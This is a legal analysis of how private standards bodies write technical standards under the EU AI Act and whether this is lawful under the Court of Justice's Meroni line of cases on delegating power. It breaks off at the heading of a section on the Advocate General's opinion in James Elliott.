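# Constitutional limits on handing AI safety rulemaking to private standards bodies

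## How private standards gain legal force under the EU AI Act

The Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on AI. It bans a few practices, including social scoring, and allows companies to sell a larger class of "high-risk" systems only if they meet requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists examples of high-risk uses, including software that sorts CVs or scores exams, credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan, AI in robot-assisted surgery and remote biometric identification.

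The legislators wrote these requirements broadly. Article 12, on record-keeping, requires a provider (the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name) to build in automatic logging, with a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". It does not specify which events to log or how long to keep the logs. Two private associations in Brussels, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards to settle these questions, and a company that follows the standards gains a legal advantage. EU constitutional law limits how much discretion the Union's institutions may give outside bodies, so it matters whether the standards involve only technical choices or also policy choices.

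### The New Approach

CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, develops standards for most products and services, and CENELEC does the same for electrical technology. Their members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries, according to the member list in iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for *prEN 18229-1*, one of the draft AI standards. Seven of these countries, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye, are outside the EU. Some members, such as Germany's DIN, are private associations, while others, such as Luxembourg's ILNAS, are state agencies. Each member must give a finished European standard the status of a national standard without altering it.

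These bodies owe their place in EU law to a 1985 reform. Until then, the Community's ministers had tried to write technical detail into directives, which required unanimity, so a single product could take years. In May 1985 the Council adopted a resolution on a "new approach" to technical harmonisation. Legislators would set only the essential requirements, meaning the level of safety or health protection a product must reach, and standards bodies would supply the technical specifications. Manufacturers could ignore the standards, but authorities would have to presume that a product built to them met the law. The Commission still explains the system this way. When someone who had been writing a report on AI standardisation complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, the Commission began its reply with the 1985 reform.

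The regulatory model developed around toys, machinery and lifts. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* describes how the AI Act applies it to a very different subject, since the Act's essential requirements protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety. A laboratory can test whether a cable overheats, but whether an exam-scoring system treats pupils fairly depends partly on what one counts as fair.

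### One standard from request to citation

Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 sets out the process by which the Commission requests a standard and the standards bodies draft it and send it back. EN 18286 is the first AI standard to complete this process. It covers quality management, meaning the internal procedures and responsibilities that Article 17 of the AI Act requires of every provider of a high-risk system.

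The process begins with a standardisation request, a Commission decision that specifies which standards it wants, what they must cover and when they are due. Member state representatives vote on the request in a committee, and the standards bodies may accept or refuse it. The Commission made its first AI request in May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, and CEN and CENELEC accepted. The Commission updated the request in June 2025 to match the Act as adopted.

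JTC 21, the joint technical committee of CEN and CENELEC on AI, then drafts the standards. The Danish standards body runs its secretariat. About 195 people were eligible to answer a 2025 survey of the committee's participants, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). In the committee's working groups, an editor circulates a draft, experts send comments, and the editor proposes a response to each one. Experts who disagree with a response can request reconsideration, and the group settles those requests in meetings. The whole process is confidential. The Commission has no vote, but it sees drafts before the public does and can object early.

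Next comes the public enquiry, in which national standards bodies publish the draft, collect comments in their own countries and cast a national vote. For EN 18286 the enquiry ran for twelve weeks, from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Commenting is fairly easy in practice, since CEN reported in 2025 that 31 of its 34 national members ran an online platform for it. The draft drew 1,288 comments and failed the vote, both on the number of national members in favour and on the count weighted by population. The working group went through the disputed comments at a five-day meeting in London in March.

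A revised text went to a formal vote, in which the national members can only accept or reject the standard. The vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and the members approved the text. Companies cannot vote at this stage, because a 2022 amendment to Regulation 1025/2012 lets only national standards bodies adopt requested standards. CEN and CENELEC published the standard in July, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first in support of the Act.

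A standard gains special effect in EU law only when the European Commission cites it, not when the standards bodies publish it. Citing a standard means publishing its reference (the number and title, not the text) in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission must first assess the text, and in its *General FAQ* it promises a substantive review of whether each AI standard accurately reflects the Act. The Commission cited EN 18286 by Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives 14 October 2026 as the effective date. The citation came three years and five months after the first request for standards.

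### What Article 40 gives a company

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, if a high-risk system conforms to a standard cited in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law, and it does not create this presumption of conformity until it is cited. Smith, in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, calls this one of the most widely misunderstood points in the field. EN 18286 was already a harmonised standard in July 2026, but providers could not rely on it for a presumption until October.

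The presumption of conformity is rebuttable. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a guide by the law firm CMS, describes it as a shift in the burden of proof, so that authorities can still ask questions but must show that a company which followed the standard has broken the law. Standards are voluntary in law, and a company may meet the requirement in its own way. It must then make the whole argument itself, to an authority for which the standard is the obvious benchmark, and this burden can be considerable. The Court of Justice went further in *James Elliott Construction* (2016), holding that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law.

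Annex ZA, a table at the back of each standard, matches the standard's clauses to articles of the Act. A provider gets no presumption of conformity for any requirement the table leaves out.

The draft European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, illustrates what such a standard adds to the Act. The Act uses the word "traceability" without defining it. In the draft, traceability under Article 12 means that the system's functioning can be reconstructed from the logs well enough for an authority or the provider to verify that it stayed within its intended purpose. The draft also requires the provider, if a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, to keep the logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. If the Commission cites the text in this form, a provider that follows this rule will benefit from the presumption of conformity, although neither Parliament nor the Council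 voted on the rule.

Article 40 also covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and similar products. The Commission has not yet requested standards for them, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated 21 October 2026). It instead points developers to a code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

### When a standard replaces an outside assessor

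For biometric systems, the use of standards can also determine who checks compliance. Providers of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those for recruitment, education and credit, assess their own systems before selling them. Under Article 43, providers of systems for remote biometric identification, emotion recognition or sorting people by sensitive characteristics may do so only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself. If neither exists, or if a provider has followed a standard only in part, the provider must use a notified body, which is an outside assessor designated by a member state. The same applies where the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, but only for the restricted part.

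Article 43 gives standards a larger effect than the presumption of conformity, which helps a company once an authority asks questions. Under Article 43, a provider can put a face-recognition system on the market without an independent check if it has followed a standard that private bodies wrote and the Commission approved. Providers of biometric systems can hardly use this route yet, because the only standard cited so far covers quality management, and none covers the Act's requirements on data, accuracy or human oversight.

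### The AI standards and where each stands

The Commission's request covers ten subjects: risk management, the quality and governance of data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. JTC 21 has spread these over a changing set of documents, which Luxembourg's standards office lists, as of July 2026, in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). The national bodies that run the enquiries give later dates, in SFS's *prEN 18228* (2026) for Finland and, for Germany, in DIN (2026) on risk management and DIN (2026) on human oversight. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) is a catalogue entry for cybersecurity.

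| Subject (article of the Act) | Document | Latest recorded stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management (17) | EN 18286:2026 | Cited, 14 October 2026 | Digital Policy Alert |
| Risk management (9) | prEN 18228 | Enquiry; closed 9 July 2026 in Finland, 11 November in Germany | SFS, DIN |
| Data quality and governance (10) | prEN 18284 | Draft; due to reach the Commission by 15 June 2026, in development in July | ETUC, Portail Qualité |
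| Bias (10) | prEN 18283 | As for data quality | ETUC, Portail Qualité |
| Logging (12) | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry from 28 May 2026 | iTeh Standards |
| Transparency (13) | prEN 18229-2 | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
| Human oversight (14) | prEN 18229-3 | Enquiry; closed 7 October 2026 in Germany | DIN |
| Accuracy and robustness (15) | Formerly prEN 18229-2 | Draft on its way to the Commission, February 2026 | ETUC |
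| Cybersecurity (15) | prEN 18282 | Enquiry from 7 May 2026 | iTeh Standards |
| Conformity assessment (43) | prEN 18285 | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |

EN 18286 is the only AI standard with a recorded citation as of December 2026. The European Parliament's briefing described all the others as still in development in late October, and the German enquiry on risk management stayed open well into November.

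Draft numbers in older commentary may be out of date. Until early 2026, prEN 18229-1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and prEN 18229-2 covered accuracy and robustness. JTC 21 has since split prEN 18229-1 into three parts and given the number 18229-2 to transparency. The main items on the Luxembourg list of July include no general draft on accuracy and robustness, only narrower ones such as a method for evaluating computer vision systems.

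### The delay and the new timetable

The first request set a deadline of April 2025. That month, the standards bodies admitted that they were behind and would probably finish in 2026 (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). The European Parliament's briefing gives the revised deadline as August 2025, while slides on JTC 21's work for the Council of the EU give August 2026, but the standards bodies missed both dates.

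The drafters were delayed partly because they began work from a bill and had to adjust to the final law. They also could not simply adopt existing international standards. The Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the best known of these, ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, is not fully aligned with the Act. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls for standards aimed at risks to the people a system affects rather than at the goals of the organisation that runs it. The drafts also depend on one another. The logging draft incorporates parts of the risk management draft and the quality management standard, so problems with either hold up the logging draft.

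In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. Under the package, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small drafting group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft that passed its enquiry, the first vote by national members, could be published without the usual second, formal vote. Fewer people would therefore settle the text. Members can still reject a draft at enquiry, as they did with EN 18286, but if they pass it, they lose the chance to reject the changes editors make in response to their comments.

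The Act's rules for the Annex III uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices, from 2 August 2027. Parliament and Council postponed the Annex III rules by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the product rules by twelve, to 2 August 2028, citing the missing standards as one reason. They did so in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. Raposo, a critic of the Act's burdens, objects in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the legislators delayed the rules but left their substance largely unchanged.

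The European Commission (2025) originally proposed a more flexible start date for the high-risk rules, which depended on the Commission adopting a decision that adequate support for compliance was available. Harmonised standards, common specifications and Commission guidelines would all count as support. The Annex III rules would apply six months after the decision and the product rules twelve months after it. Without a decision, they would apply on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The decision would therefore have brought the start dates forward only if the Commission had adopted it before June 2027 for the Annex III uses, or before August 2027 for products.

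Under that scheme, Parliament and Council would have set only the latest possible date, and the Commission would have chosen the actual one, partly based on how fast two private associations finished their work. The associations would not have had a veto, since the Commission could have relied on its own guidelines or specifications. But companies with employees on JTC 21 would have had a reason to go slowly, because each month of delay might have postponed their obligations by a month. Parliament and Council dropped the trigger and turned the two outer limits into fixed dates. Slow drafting still changed when the law applies, but only through a vote of both legislators.

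Because the application dates are fixed, providers bear most of the risk of further delay in the standards. The logging standard is due to be published on 30 May 2027, according to its catalogue entry. The Commission took about three months to cite EN 18286 after its publication. At that pace, the logging standard would gain legal effect in late summer, about three months before the Annex III rules begin to apply. If other drafts slip past December 2027, providers will have to meet the requirements without a presumption of conformity, and those that sell biometric systems will need a notified body.

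## The tests EU law sets for delegating power

The EU treaties have no general rule on when an institution may delegate one of its powers to an outside body. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has set the limits in its judgments, starting in 1958 with a dispute over scrap metal. Lawyers call these limits the Meroni doctrine, after the companies that brought the case. Later cases concerned pensions, short selling, coast guards and failing banks, but none concerned technical standards. Whether the doctrine applies to standards bodies is a separate question, partly because standards are not among the types of legal act that the Treaties list, as Hofmann notes in *The Incorporation of Global Standards into the EU as a ‘Regulatory Union’*.

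### Meroni and the scrap levy

In the 1950s the steelmakers of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, were short of scrap iron and had to import some at a higher price. The High Authority, the Community's executive and predecessor of today's Commission, wanted to stop domestic prices from rising to the import price. It made every steelmaker that used scrap contribute to a fund, which refunded the extra cost to importers. Each company paid a uniform rate per tonne of scrap it bought. As a hypothetical example, if imported scrap cost 20 more per tonne than domestic scrap and made up a quarter of all scrap bought, a rate of 5 per tonne would cover the refunds.

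Two private companies in Brussels ran the system and set the rate. When a steelmaker did not pay, the High Authority could issue an enforceable decision. On 24 October 1956 it issued one against each of two Italian sister companies named Meroni, and both went to the Court. According to *The Court of Justice in the Archives Project* (Patrin, 2021), a study of the case file, they complained that nobody had explained how the Brussels agencies had arrived at the sum and that the system discriminated against some companies. They did not set out to attack the delegation. The High Authority answered that it had not given full reasons because it had left the task to the agencies, and this answer helped make delegation the central issue.

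Karl Roemer was the Advocate General in the case, the member of the Court who proposes a solution before the judges rule. He did not object to delegation as such, but found that this delegation left companies with less legal protection than they would have had if the High Authority had acted itself. The High Authority had set no criteria by which a court could review the rate, and had not required the agencies to give reasons or publish data.

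On 13 June 1958 the Court annulled both decisions. It held, as Roemer had proposed, that the High Authority could not give the agencies a power subject to fewer conditions than its own under the Treaty. If the High Authority had set the levy itself, it would have had to state reasons and publish its data, but it had not imposed either duty on the agencies.

The judges went further than Roemer and asked how much an institution may delegate at all. In *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), the judgment in the twin case, the Court of Justice accepted that an institution may delegate to private bodies, but only "clearly defined executive powers". The institution sets objective criteria for such a power in advance, and a court can check each use strictly against them. The delegate carries out the institution's decision, and the result should be much the same whoever holds the power. A delegate with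 a wide margin of discretion, however, may end up making economic policy. Its choices then replace the institution's, which the Court called an "actual transfer of responsibility".

The High Authority had not specified which prices the agencies should compare, from which sources or over which months. If it had, the agencies would only have had to do a calculation, which a judge could have repeated. Without such criteria, the Court found, the agencies were making choices of economic policy. The High Authority had kept the power to refuse approval of their decisions, but this still left the agencies to choose among the remaining options, and the Court did not think it enough to prevent a transfer of responsibility.

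The Court justified the rule by the balance of powers, an idea that neither side had argued. The Treaty divides powers among the institutions, and each must stay within its own limits. The Court called this balance a fundamental guarantee for the companies subject to the Treaty. They know which institution decides about them, and they can hold it to the procedures the Treaty lays down. They lose that guarantee if an institution passes a discretionary power to a body that the Treaty did not set up for the purpose.

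Patrin (2021), in *Meroni Behind the Scenes*, argues that fixing the rate was far more political than ordinary accounting, because large steel companies mostly managed the agencies and the rate determined how much their smaller competitors had to pay. Much of this account comes from Meroni's own pleadings, and Patrin acknowledges that the company may have exaggerated the economic harm. The Court based its ruling on how much discretion the agencies had, regardless of who managed them.

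### Romano and acts with the force of law

*Romano* (98/80, 1981) concerned a public body, the Administrative Commission, a committee of government representatives that dealt with social security for migrant workers. An Italian worker in Belgium disputed how much the Belgian invalidity insurer could claw back from him after Italy also granted him a pension. The sum depended on the exchange rate between the lira and the franc, and the insurer followed the Administrative Commission's rule on exchange rates.

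The Court held that the Council could not empower such a committee to adopt acts with the force of law. The Treaty gave the task of implementing the Council's rules to the Commission, and it did not provide for court actions against such committees. National authorities could use the committee's decisions as guidance, but the decisions did not bind them or the national courts.

*Meroni* concerned the amount of discretion a body was given, whereas *Romano* concerned legal effect, so a body with very little discretion could still breach *Romano* by adopting rules that bound others. Read literally, *Romano* would have barred EU agencies from adopting any binding general rules. The Lisbon Treaty, in force since December 2009, removed much of the reason for this. Articles 263 and 277 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) allow the EU courts to review the acts of the Union's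 "bodies, offices or agencies", and Article 277 refers to their acts of general application, which presupposes that they can adopt such acts. The Court drew this conclusion in the short-selling case. Repasi (2014) goes further in *Assessment of the Judgment of the European Court of Justice*, an analysis for a member of the European Parliament, and says that the Lisbon Treaty "overruled" *Romano*. That is right for agencies of the Union, but the gap in court review that lay behind the 1981 ruling remains for any body whose acts Articles 263 and 277 do not cover.

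### The short-selling case

Short selling means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. The EU harmonised its rules on short selling in 2012, against the background of the financial crisis, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The power of the European Securities and Markets Authority* (2014). Article 28 of the new regulation gave the authority (ESMA), an EU agency, direct powers in an emergency to order traders to disclose their positions and to prohibit short sales or attach conditions to them. ESMA's measures took precedence over those of national regulators.

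The United Kingdom asked the Court to annul Article 28 (C-270/12). It argued that the power was too wide under *Meroni* and that ESMA would be adopting acts with the force of law, contrary to *Romano*. It also argued that the legislature could delegate such powers only under Articles 290 and 291 TFEU, which provide for delegation to the Commission. Finally, it argued that Article 114 TFEU, which gives the Union power to harmonise the internal market, could not be the legal basis for Article 28.

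On 22 January 2014 the Court dismissed the action. It pointed to two differences from the scrap levy. The Brussels agencies were private companies, whereas the EU legislature had created ESMA. And the legislature had surrounded ESMA's discretion with conditions, which Repasi lists in full:

- There must be a threat to the orderly working of financial markets or to the stability of the financial system, with effects across borders.
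- The national authorities must have done nothing about the threat, or not enough.
- ESMA must consider whether its measure would significantly address the threat, whether it would lead traders to shift their business to places with looser rules, and whether it would harm the efficiency of markets.
- ESMA must consult the European Systemic Risk Board, a body that monitors the financial system as a whole, and notify the national authorities concerned.
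- It must review each measure at least every three months.

The Commission could also define in more detail what counted as a threat, and did so in a separate regulation. The Court concluded that the powers were "precisely delineated", were open to judicial review in light of the legislature's objectives, and did not amount to a "very large measure of discretion". The Inner Temple Library's law-report note, *United Kingdom v European Parliament and another* (2014), highlights this last phrase.

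The Court also rejected the argument based on Articles 290 and 291. No treaty provision expressly allows agencies to receive powers, but several presuppose that they can, including those on court review of agencies' acts. ESMA's power was part of a wider set of rules that equipped national and EU supervisors, who have a high degree of professional expertise, to deal with market turmoil. The judges disagreed on the internal market point with Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen, who thought Article 28 needed a different legal basis.

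ESMA kept real discretion under these conditions because it still had to judge whether falling share prices threatened the stability of the financial system, and competent officials might disagree about that. An agency may therefore hold some discretion, provided the legislature has limited it tightly enough for a court to check.

Repasi describes this as an update of *Meroni* with two requirements: the delegate must be an EU entity created by the legislature, and conditions and criteria must limit its discretion. If both are necessary, a private body cannot benefit from the update, whatever conditions the legislature attaches. It could still receive clearly defined executive powers, as *Meroni* allowed. The Court did not explicitly say that both are necessary, and it discussed the conditions more than ESMA's public status.

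### Commission v Single Resolution Board

The Single Resolution Board is an EU agency that decides what happens to large failing banks in the euro area's banking union. The Board adopts a resolution scheme when a bank is failing, nothing else will save it, and the public interest requires action. The scheme places the bank under resolution, an alternative to ordinary insolvency, and specifies the tools to apply, such as a sale. The Commission must endorse the scheme before it can take effect.

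On 7 June 2017 the Board adopted a scheme for the Spanish bank Banco Popular, and the Commission endorsed it the same day. Two foundations sued the Board, and in 2022 the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, accepted that they could challenge the scheme directly. The Commission appealed. On 18 June 2024 the Grand Chamber of the Court of Justice, which hears the most important cases, ruled that the foundations had challenged the wrong act (C-551/22 P).

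Only an act with binding legal effects can be challenged in an annulment action, and the Board's scheme had none until the Commission endorsed it. The judges returned to *Meroni* to explain why the regulation had to work this way. Their summary of it, as reported in a digest of case law by the Court of Justice of the European Union, gives the clearest account so far of what a "broad discretionary power" is. Such a power relates in particular to the fundamental issues of a policy area, where the decision-maker needs a wide margin to reconcile objectives that sometimes conflict. In bank resolution these include financial stability, the budgets of the member states and the interests of shareholders and creditors. It makes no difference whether the delegate decides individual cases or adopts general rules.

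The Board had a wide margin of discretion, and two features of the regulation kept the arrangement lawful. Objective criteria limit when the Board may act and which tools it may use. And the Commission, or in some cases the Council, makes the final assessment of the discretionary aspects. It has real means of doing so, at least on paper:

- A Commission representative may attend the Board's meetings, take part in the debates and see all the documents.
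- After it receives a scheme, the Commission has 24 hours to endorse it or object to its discretionary aspects. On two matters, the public interest test and the amount of money from the resolution fund, it has 12 hours to propose that the Council object.
- If the Commission or the Council objects to a discretionary aspect, the Board must change the scheme within eight hours in line with their reasons.

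The High Authority in *Meroni* could only withhold its approval, whereas the Commission can replace the Board's assessment with its own and so helps decide the content.

The General Court had tried to make the Board answerable for the technical parts of a scheme and the Commission for the discretionary parts. The Grand Chamber rejected this division because the two parts were "inextricably linked". When the Commission endorses a scheme, it adopts the information and reasons in it and must answer for the whole scheme in court. Anyone affected can sue the Commission and argue in that case that the Board's scheme was unlawful.

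This ruling relies heavily on the formal power to object. In the Banco Popular decision, the Commission said within a day that it agreed with the scheme and the Board's reasons, and the Court did not ask how thoroughly the Commission had checked them. The Commission's responsibility does not guarantee every affected party a hearing either. In *Judgment of the Court (Seventh Chamber)* (2025), on Sberbank of Russia, the Court of Justice again treated the Board's scheme as a preparatory act that nobody can challenge directly. The action against the Commission's endorsement also failed, for lack of direct concern.

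In *ABLV Bank v SRB* (C-602/22 P), decided on 11 December 2025, the Grand Chamber considered the contrasting case of a Board decision in which the Commission has no role. ABLV, a Latvian bank, could no longer make payments in dollars after the US Treasury proposed in February 2018 to designate it a money-laundering concern. The European Central Bank found that it was failing or likely to fail, and the Board decided that the public interest did not require a resolution scheme. Budinska's *Another Piece of the Puzzle of the Non-Delegation Doctrine?* describes the Advocate General's opinion as centred on whether the Board could decide without the Commission's approval.

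The Court held that the Single Resolution Board can refuse resolution without the endorsement of other institutions. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly case law digest* (2026), the judges gave two reasons. First, to refuse a scheme, the Board need only find that the legal conditions are not met, so it never has to choose between tools, which would require balancing competing interests. Second, a refusal only ends the procedure, without imposing measures or committing money. The judges added that their 2024 ruling had concerned only resolution schemes, and that they had never said the Board could not adopt any binding act. The Board's chair, Dominique Laboureix, welcomed the confirmation.

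### What only the legislature may decide

The *Meroni* line of cases deals with bodies outside the main institutions. A related rule, in Article 290 TFEU, limits what Parliament and the Council may leave even to the Commission. A law may empower the Commission to supplement or amend its "non-essential elements", but the essential elements of an area must stay in the law itself.

The leading case on what counts as essential is *Parliament v Council* (C-355/10, 2012). The Schengen Borders Code, the EU law on crossing the external borders, included a simplified procedure for adopting additional border surveillance measures. In 2010 the Council used this procedure to adopt rules for sea patrols coordinated by Frontex, the EU's border agency. Under the rules, guards could stop, board, search and seize ships, apprehend the people on board and take them to a country outside the EU. Parliament objected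 that such rules belonged in legislation.

The Court agreed and annulled the decision on two grounds, though it left the rules in force until the legislature replaced them, which Parliament and the Council did in 2014. First, deciding which powers of compulsion border guards should have is a political choice, because it means weighing conflicting interests. Second, the powers could interfere with the fundamental rights of the people intercepted to such an extent that the EU legislature had to be involved. The Court also held that the legislature must base its decision about what is essential on objective factors that a court can review.

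The rule applies to product regulation too. A directive required energy labels to show consumers how much energy an appliance consumes "during use", but under the Commission's detailed rules laboratories tested vacuum cleaners with an empty dust container. In *Dyson v Commission* (C-44/16 P, 2017) the Court held that information about consumption in use was an essential element of the directive. The Commission therefore could not undermine that legislative choice through its test method, and had to choose a test as close as possible to real conditions.

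Palumbo (2025), in *Delegated Powers, Political Choices*, combines these cases with *Meroni* into one set of criteria. On this reading, the EU legislature must itself balance different interests where a problem is controversial, and lay down the basis for any serious interference with fundamental rights. Palumbo applies the criteria to the duty of large online platforms and developers of the most powerful AI models to assess "systemic risks", and concludes that this duty leaves companies and the Commission making choices that belong to Parliament and the Council. This is one scholar's argument, and the Court has mostly kept the two lines of case law apart. In the short-selling case, for instance, it placed ESMA's power outside Articles 290 and 291. Still, the combination makes sense, because if the legislature may not give a choice to the Commission, which answers to Parliament, it is hard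 to see how it could give the same choice to a body under weaker political control.

### Whether the doctrine still holds

Many scholars have doubted that a ruling about a scrap levy should govern modern administration. From the 1990s the EU set up agencies for medicines, aviation safety, chemicals and food, and several scholars in Patrin's survey of the debate observed that these agencies already exercised more power than *Meroni* allowed. Some concluded that the doctrine did not apply to agencies, and others that it should bar only the delegation of basic choices. Jean-Paul Jacqué argued that the balance of powers had originally protected individuals as the separation of powers does in a state, and that other safeguards, such as fundamental rights, had since developed. Merijn Chamon read the 1958 judgment as mainly about private parties' right to go to court, which agencies can respect.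 The Commission had its own interest in a strict reading, which helped it keep executive power from moving to the agencies.

Other critics hold that the Court itself gave up the strict version in its 2014 short-selling judgment. Stanley, in *Super-agencies and the regulation of financial markets*, saw the judgment as "unequivocal support to an expansive view of the EU's competence". *The European Court of Justice selling us short?* calls the ruling disappointing because it is brief and does not fully engage with the Advocate General's arguments. Chamon complained that the Court had set only vague conditions for limiting an agency's powers.

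The claim that the doctrine is outdated is strongest for EU agencies, which have a founding regulation and whose acts the EU courts can review since the Lisbon Treaty. A private body of the kind that ran the scrap levy has neither safeguard. Chamon's reading even makes the doctrine stricter for such a body, because if the point of *Meroni* was access to a court, the objection to delegation is strongest when no court reviews the delegate's decisions.

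In 2014 the Court upheld ESMA's power because of the conditions attached to it. *Short selling regulation upheld* (2014), a note from Brick Court Chambers, the barristers' chambers that had represented the United Kingdom, observes that to reach its result the Court "had to stress" how narrowly the regulation confined the power. The later rulings do not suggest that the Court has lost interest in such limits. In 2024 the Grand Chamber relied on *Meroni* to decide which institution must defend a resolution scheme in court, and in 2025 it let the Board act alone only after checking that its discretion was narrower than in a full scheme.

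The critics have a point about how strict the doctrine is in practice. In all three agency cases, the Court upheld the arrangement the legislature had chosen. It has also never said how precise the criteria must be, so a lawyer can only compare a new delegation with those in the decided cases.

### Questions to put to a delegation

The cases yield ten questions for anyone assessing whether a delegation is lawful.

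1. Has an institution handed over a power at all, or does it treat the outside body's text as a proposal and take the decision itself? (*Meroni*; *Commission v SRB*)
2. Do the duties that would bind the institution, such as stating reasons and publishing data, also bind the delegate? If they do not, the delegate has more freedom than the institution had to give. (*Meroni*)
3. Has the institution or the legislature set objective criteria in advance, precise enough for a court to check the delegate's result against them? (*Meroni*; the short-selling case)
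4. Does the delegate have to reconcile objectives that conflict, or only establish whether set conditions are met? (*Commission v SRB*; *ABLV*)
5. Is the delegate a Union body that the legislature created, or a private one? The Court has accepted limited discretion for Union bodies, and for private bodies only clearly defined executive powers. (The short-selling case; *Meroni*)
6. Do the delegate's acts bind others by themselves, and if so, can the EU courts review them? (*Romano*, as the short-selling case has qualified it)
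7. Can the institution change the content of what the delegate proposes, or only refuse it? A bare power to refuse is not enough where the delegate has wide discretion. (*Meroni*; *Commission v SRB*)
8. Which institution answers in court for the discretionary parts, including the reasons behind them? (*Commission v SRB*)
9. Does the delegate's decision impose measures on anyone or commit money, or does it merely close a procedure? (*ABLV*)
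10. Does the delegated choice settle an essential element of the law, or allow a serious interference with fundamental rights? If so, it belongs in the legislative act, whoever the delegate is. (Article 290 TFEU; *Parliament v Council*; *Dyson*)

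## Whether standards bodies hold delegated power at all

The limits on delegation apply only if an institution has handed over a power. CEN and CENELEC draft the AI standards and the Commission cites them, but lawyers disagree about whether this is delegation. Some hold that two private associations write documents the Commission may choose to use, while others hold that the associations exercise part of the Union's own rule-making power, so the limits in *Meroni* and the later cases apply.

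According to *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction* (van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin, 2017), lawyers as late as 2014 thought it self-evident that technical standards were voluntary and could never be part of EU law. The Court of Justice unsettled that belief in 2016 with its judgment in *James Elliott Construction*.

### The James Elliott case

James Elliott Construction, an Irish company, built a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin. The specifications required the floors to rest on 225 millimetres of compacted crushed rock, which Irish Asphalt supplied. After completion, cracks in the floors and ceilings made the building unusable. James Elliott Construction repaired it for €1.5 million and in June 2008 claimed compensation from Irish Asphalt.

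In 2011 the Irish High Court found that pyrite, a mineral containing sulphur, had caused the damage. Rock taken from the building did not meet the Irish standard I.S. EN 13242:2002, particularly on sulphur. Ireland's standards body had adopted this text from a European standard that CEN wrote at the Commission's request. The Commission had cited the European standard in 2003. The court held that Irish Asphalt had breached a term that Irish law implies into sales contracts, which requires goods to be of "merchantable quality".

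The Supreme Court rejected Irish Asphalt's appeal on Irish law but referred questions of EU law to the Court of Justice, a step called a preliminary reference. It asked, among other things, whether only the tests named in the standard could prove a breach, and whether a judge had to presume that rock covered by the standard was fit for use. The Court of Justice first had to decide whether it could interpret a harmonised standard. Article 267 TFEU lets it interpret acts of the Union's "institutions, bodies, offices or agencies", but CEN is a private non-profit association under Belgian law.

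In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), five judges of the Court of Justice held that the Court could interpret a standard written by a private association. They started from older cases on bodies that the Community had set up by treaty with other countries, such as the association council with Turkey. The Court had interpreted those bodies' acts, even non-binding ones, because they implemented EU law and had to mean the same thing in every member state. It had never before applied this reasoning to a private association.

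The main argument concerned legal effects. A building product that met a cited standard had a presumption of conformity, could carry the CE marking and could circulate throughout the Union, and member states could not add their own requirements. Nobody can tell whether a product has these advantages without reading the standard, so the standard "forms part of EU law". The judges acknowledged that a manufacturer could prove conformity in another way, but held that this did not remove the standard's legal effects.

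They then turned to the Commission's role. CEN had drafted the text, but the Commission had "initiated, managed and monitored" the work. The Court took this from the Commission's request to CEN, then known as a mandate:

- The Commission specified, by families and sub-families of products, which characteristics the standards had to cover.
- CEN needed the Commission's acceptance of its work programme, and had to submit any additions for analysis.
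- CEN had to report on progress and present its final drafts, so that the Commission could confirm that they complied with the mandate.

The Court added that the Commission enforces cited standards by suing member states that undercut them, as it had done against Germany in 2014. All of this describes the Commission's formal powers. The judges did not examine how closely it had supervised the clause on sulphur, which relied on a test method from another standard that CEN had adopted without a mandate.

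None of this helped Irish Asphalt, because the Court held that the directive and the standard governed market access and not private contracts. The Irish courts could therefore accept other tests, carried out at other times, and did not have to presume that the rock was of merchantable quality.

The judgment does not mention delegation or *Meroni*. The Court did not say whether CEN or the Commission is the legal author of a cited standard, or whether the Commission's control was strong enough to make the arrangement lawful. No one had raised these questions, because the dispute was about a building contract.

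### The Advocate General's "controlled" delegation

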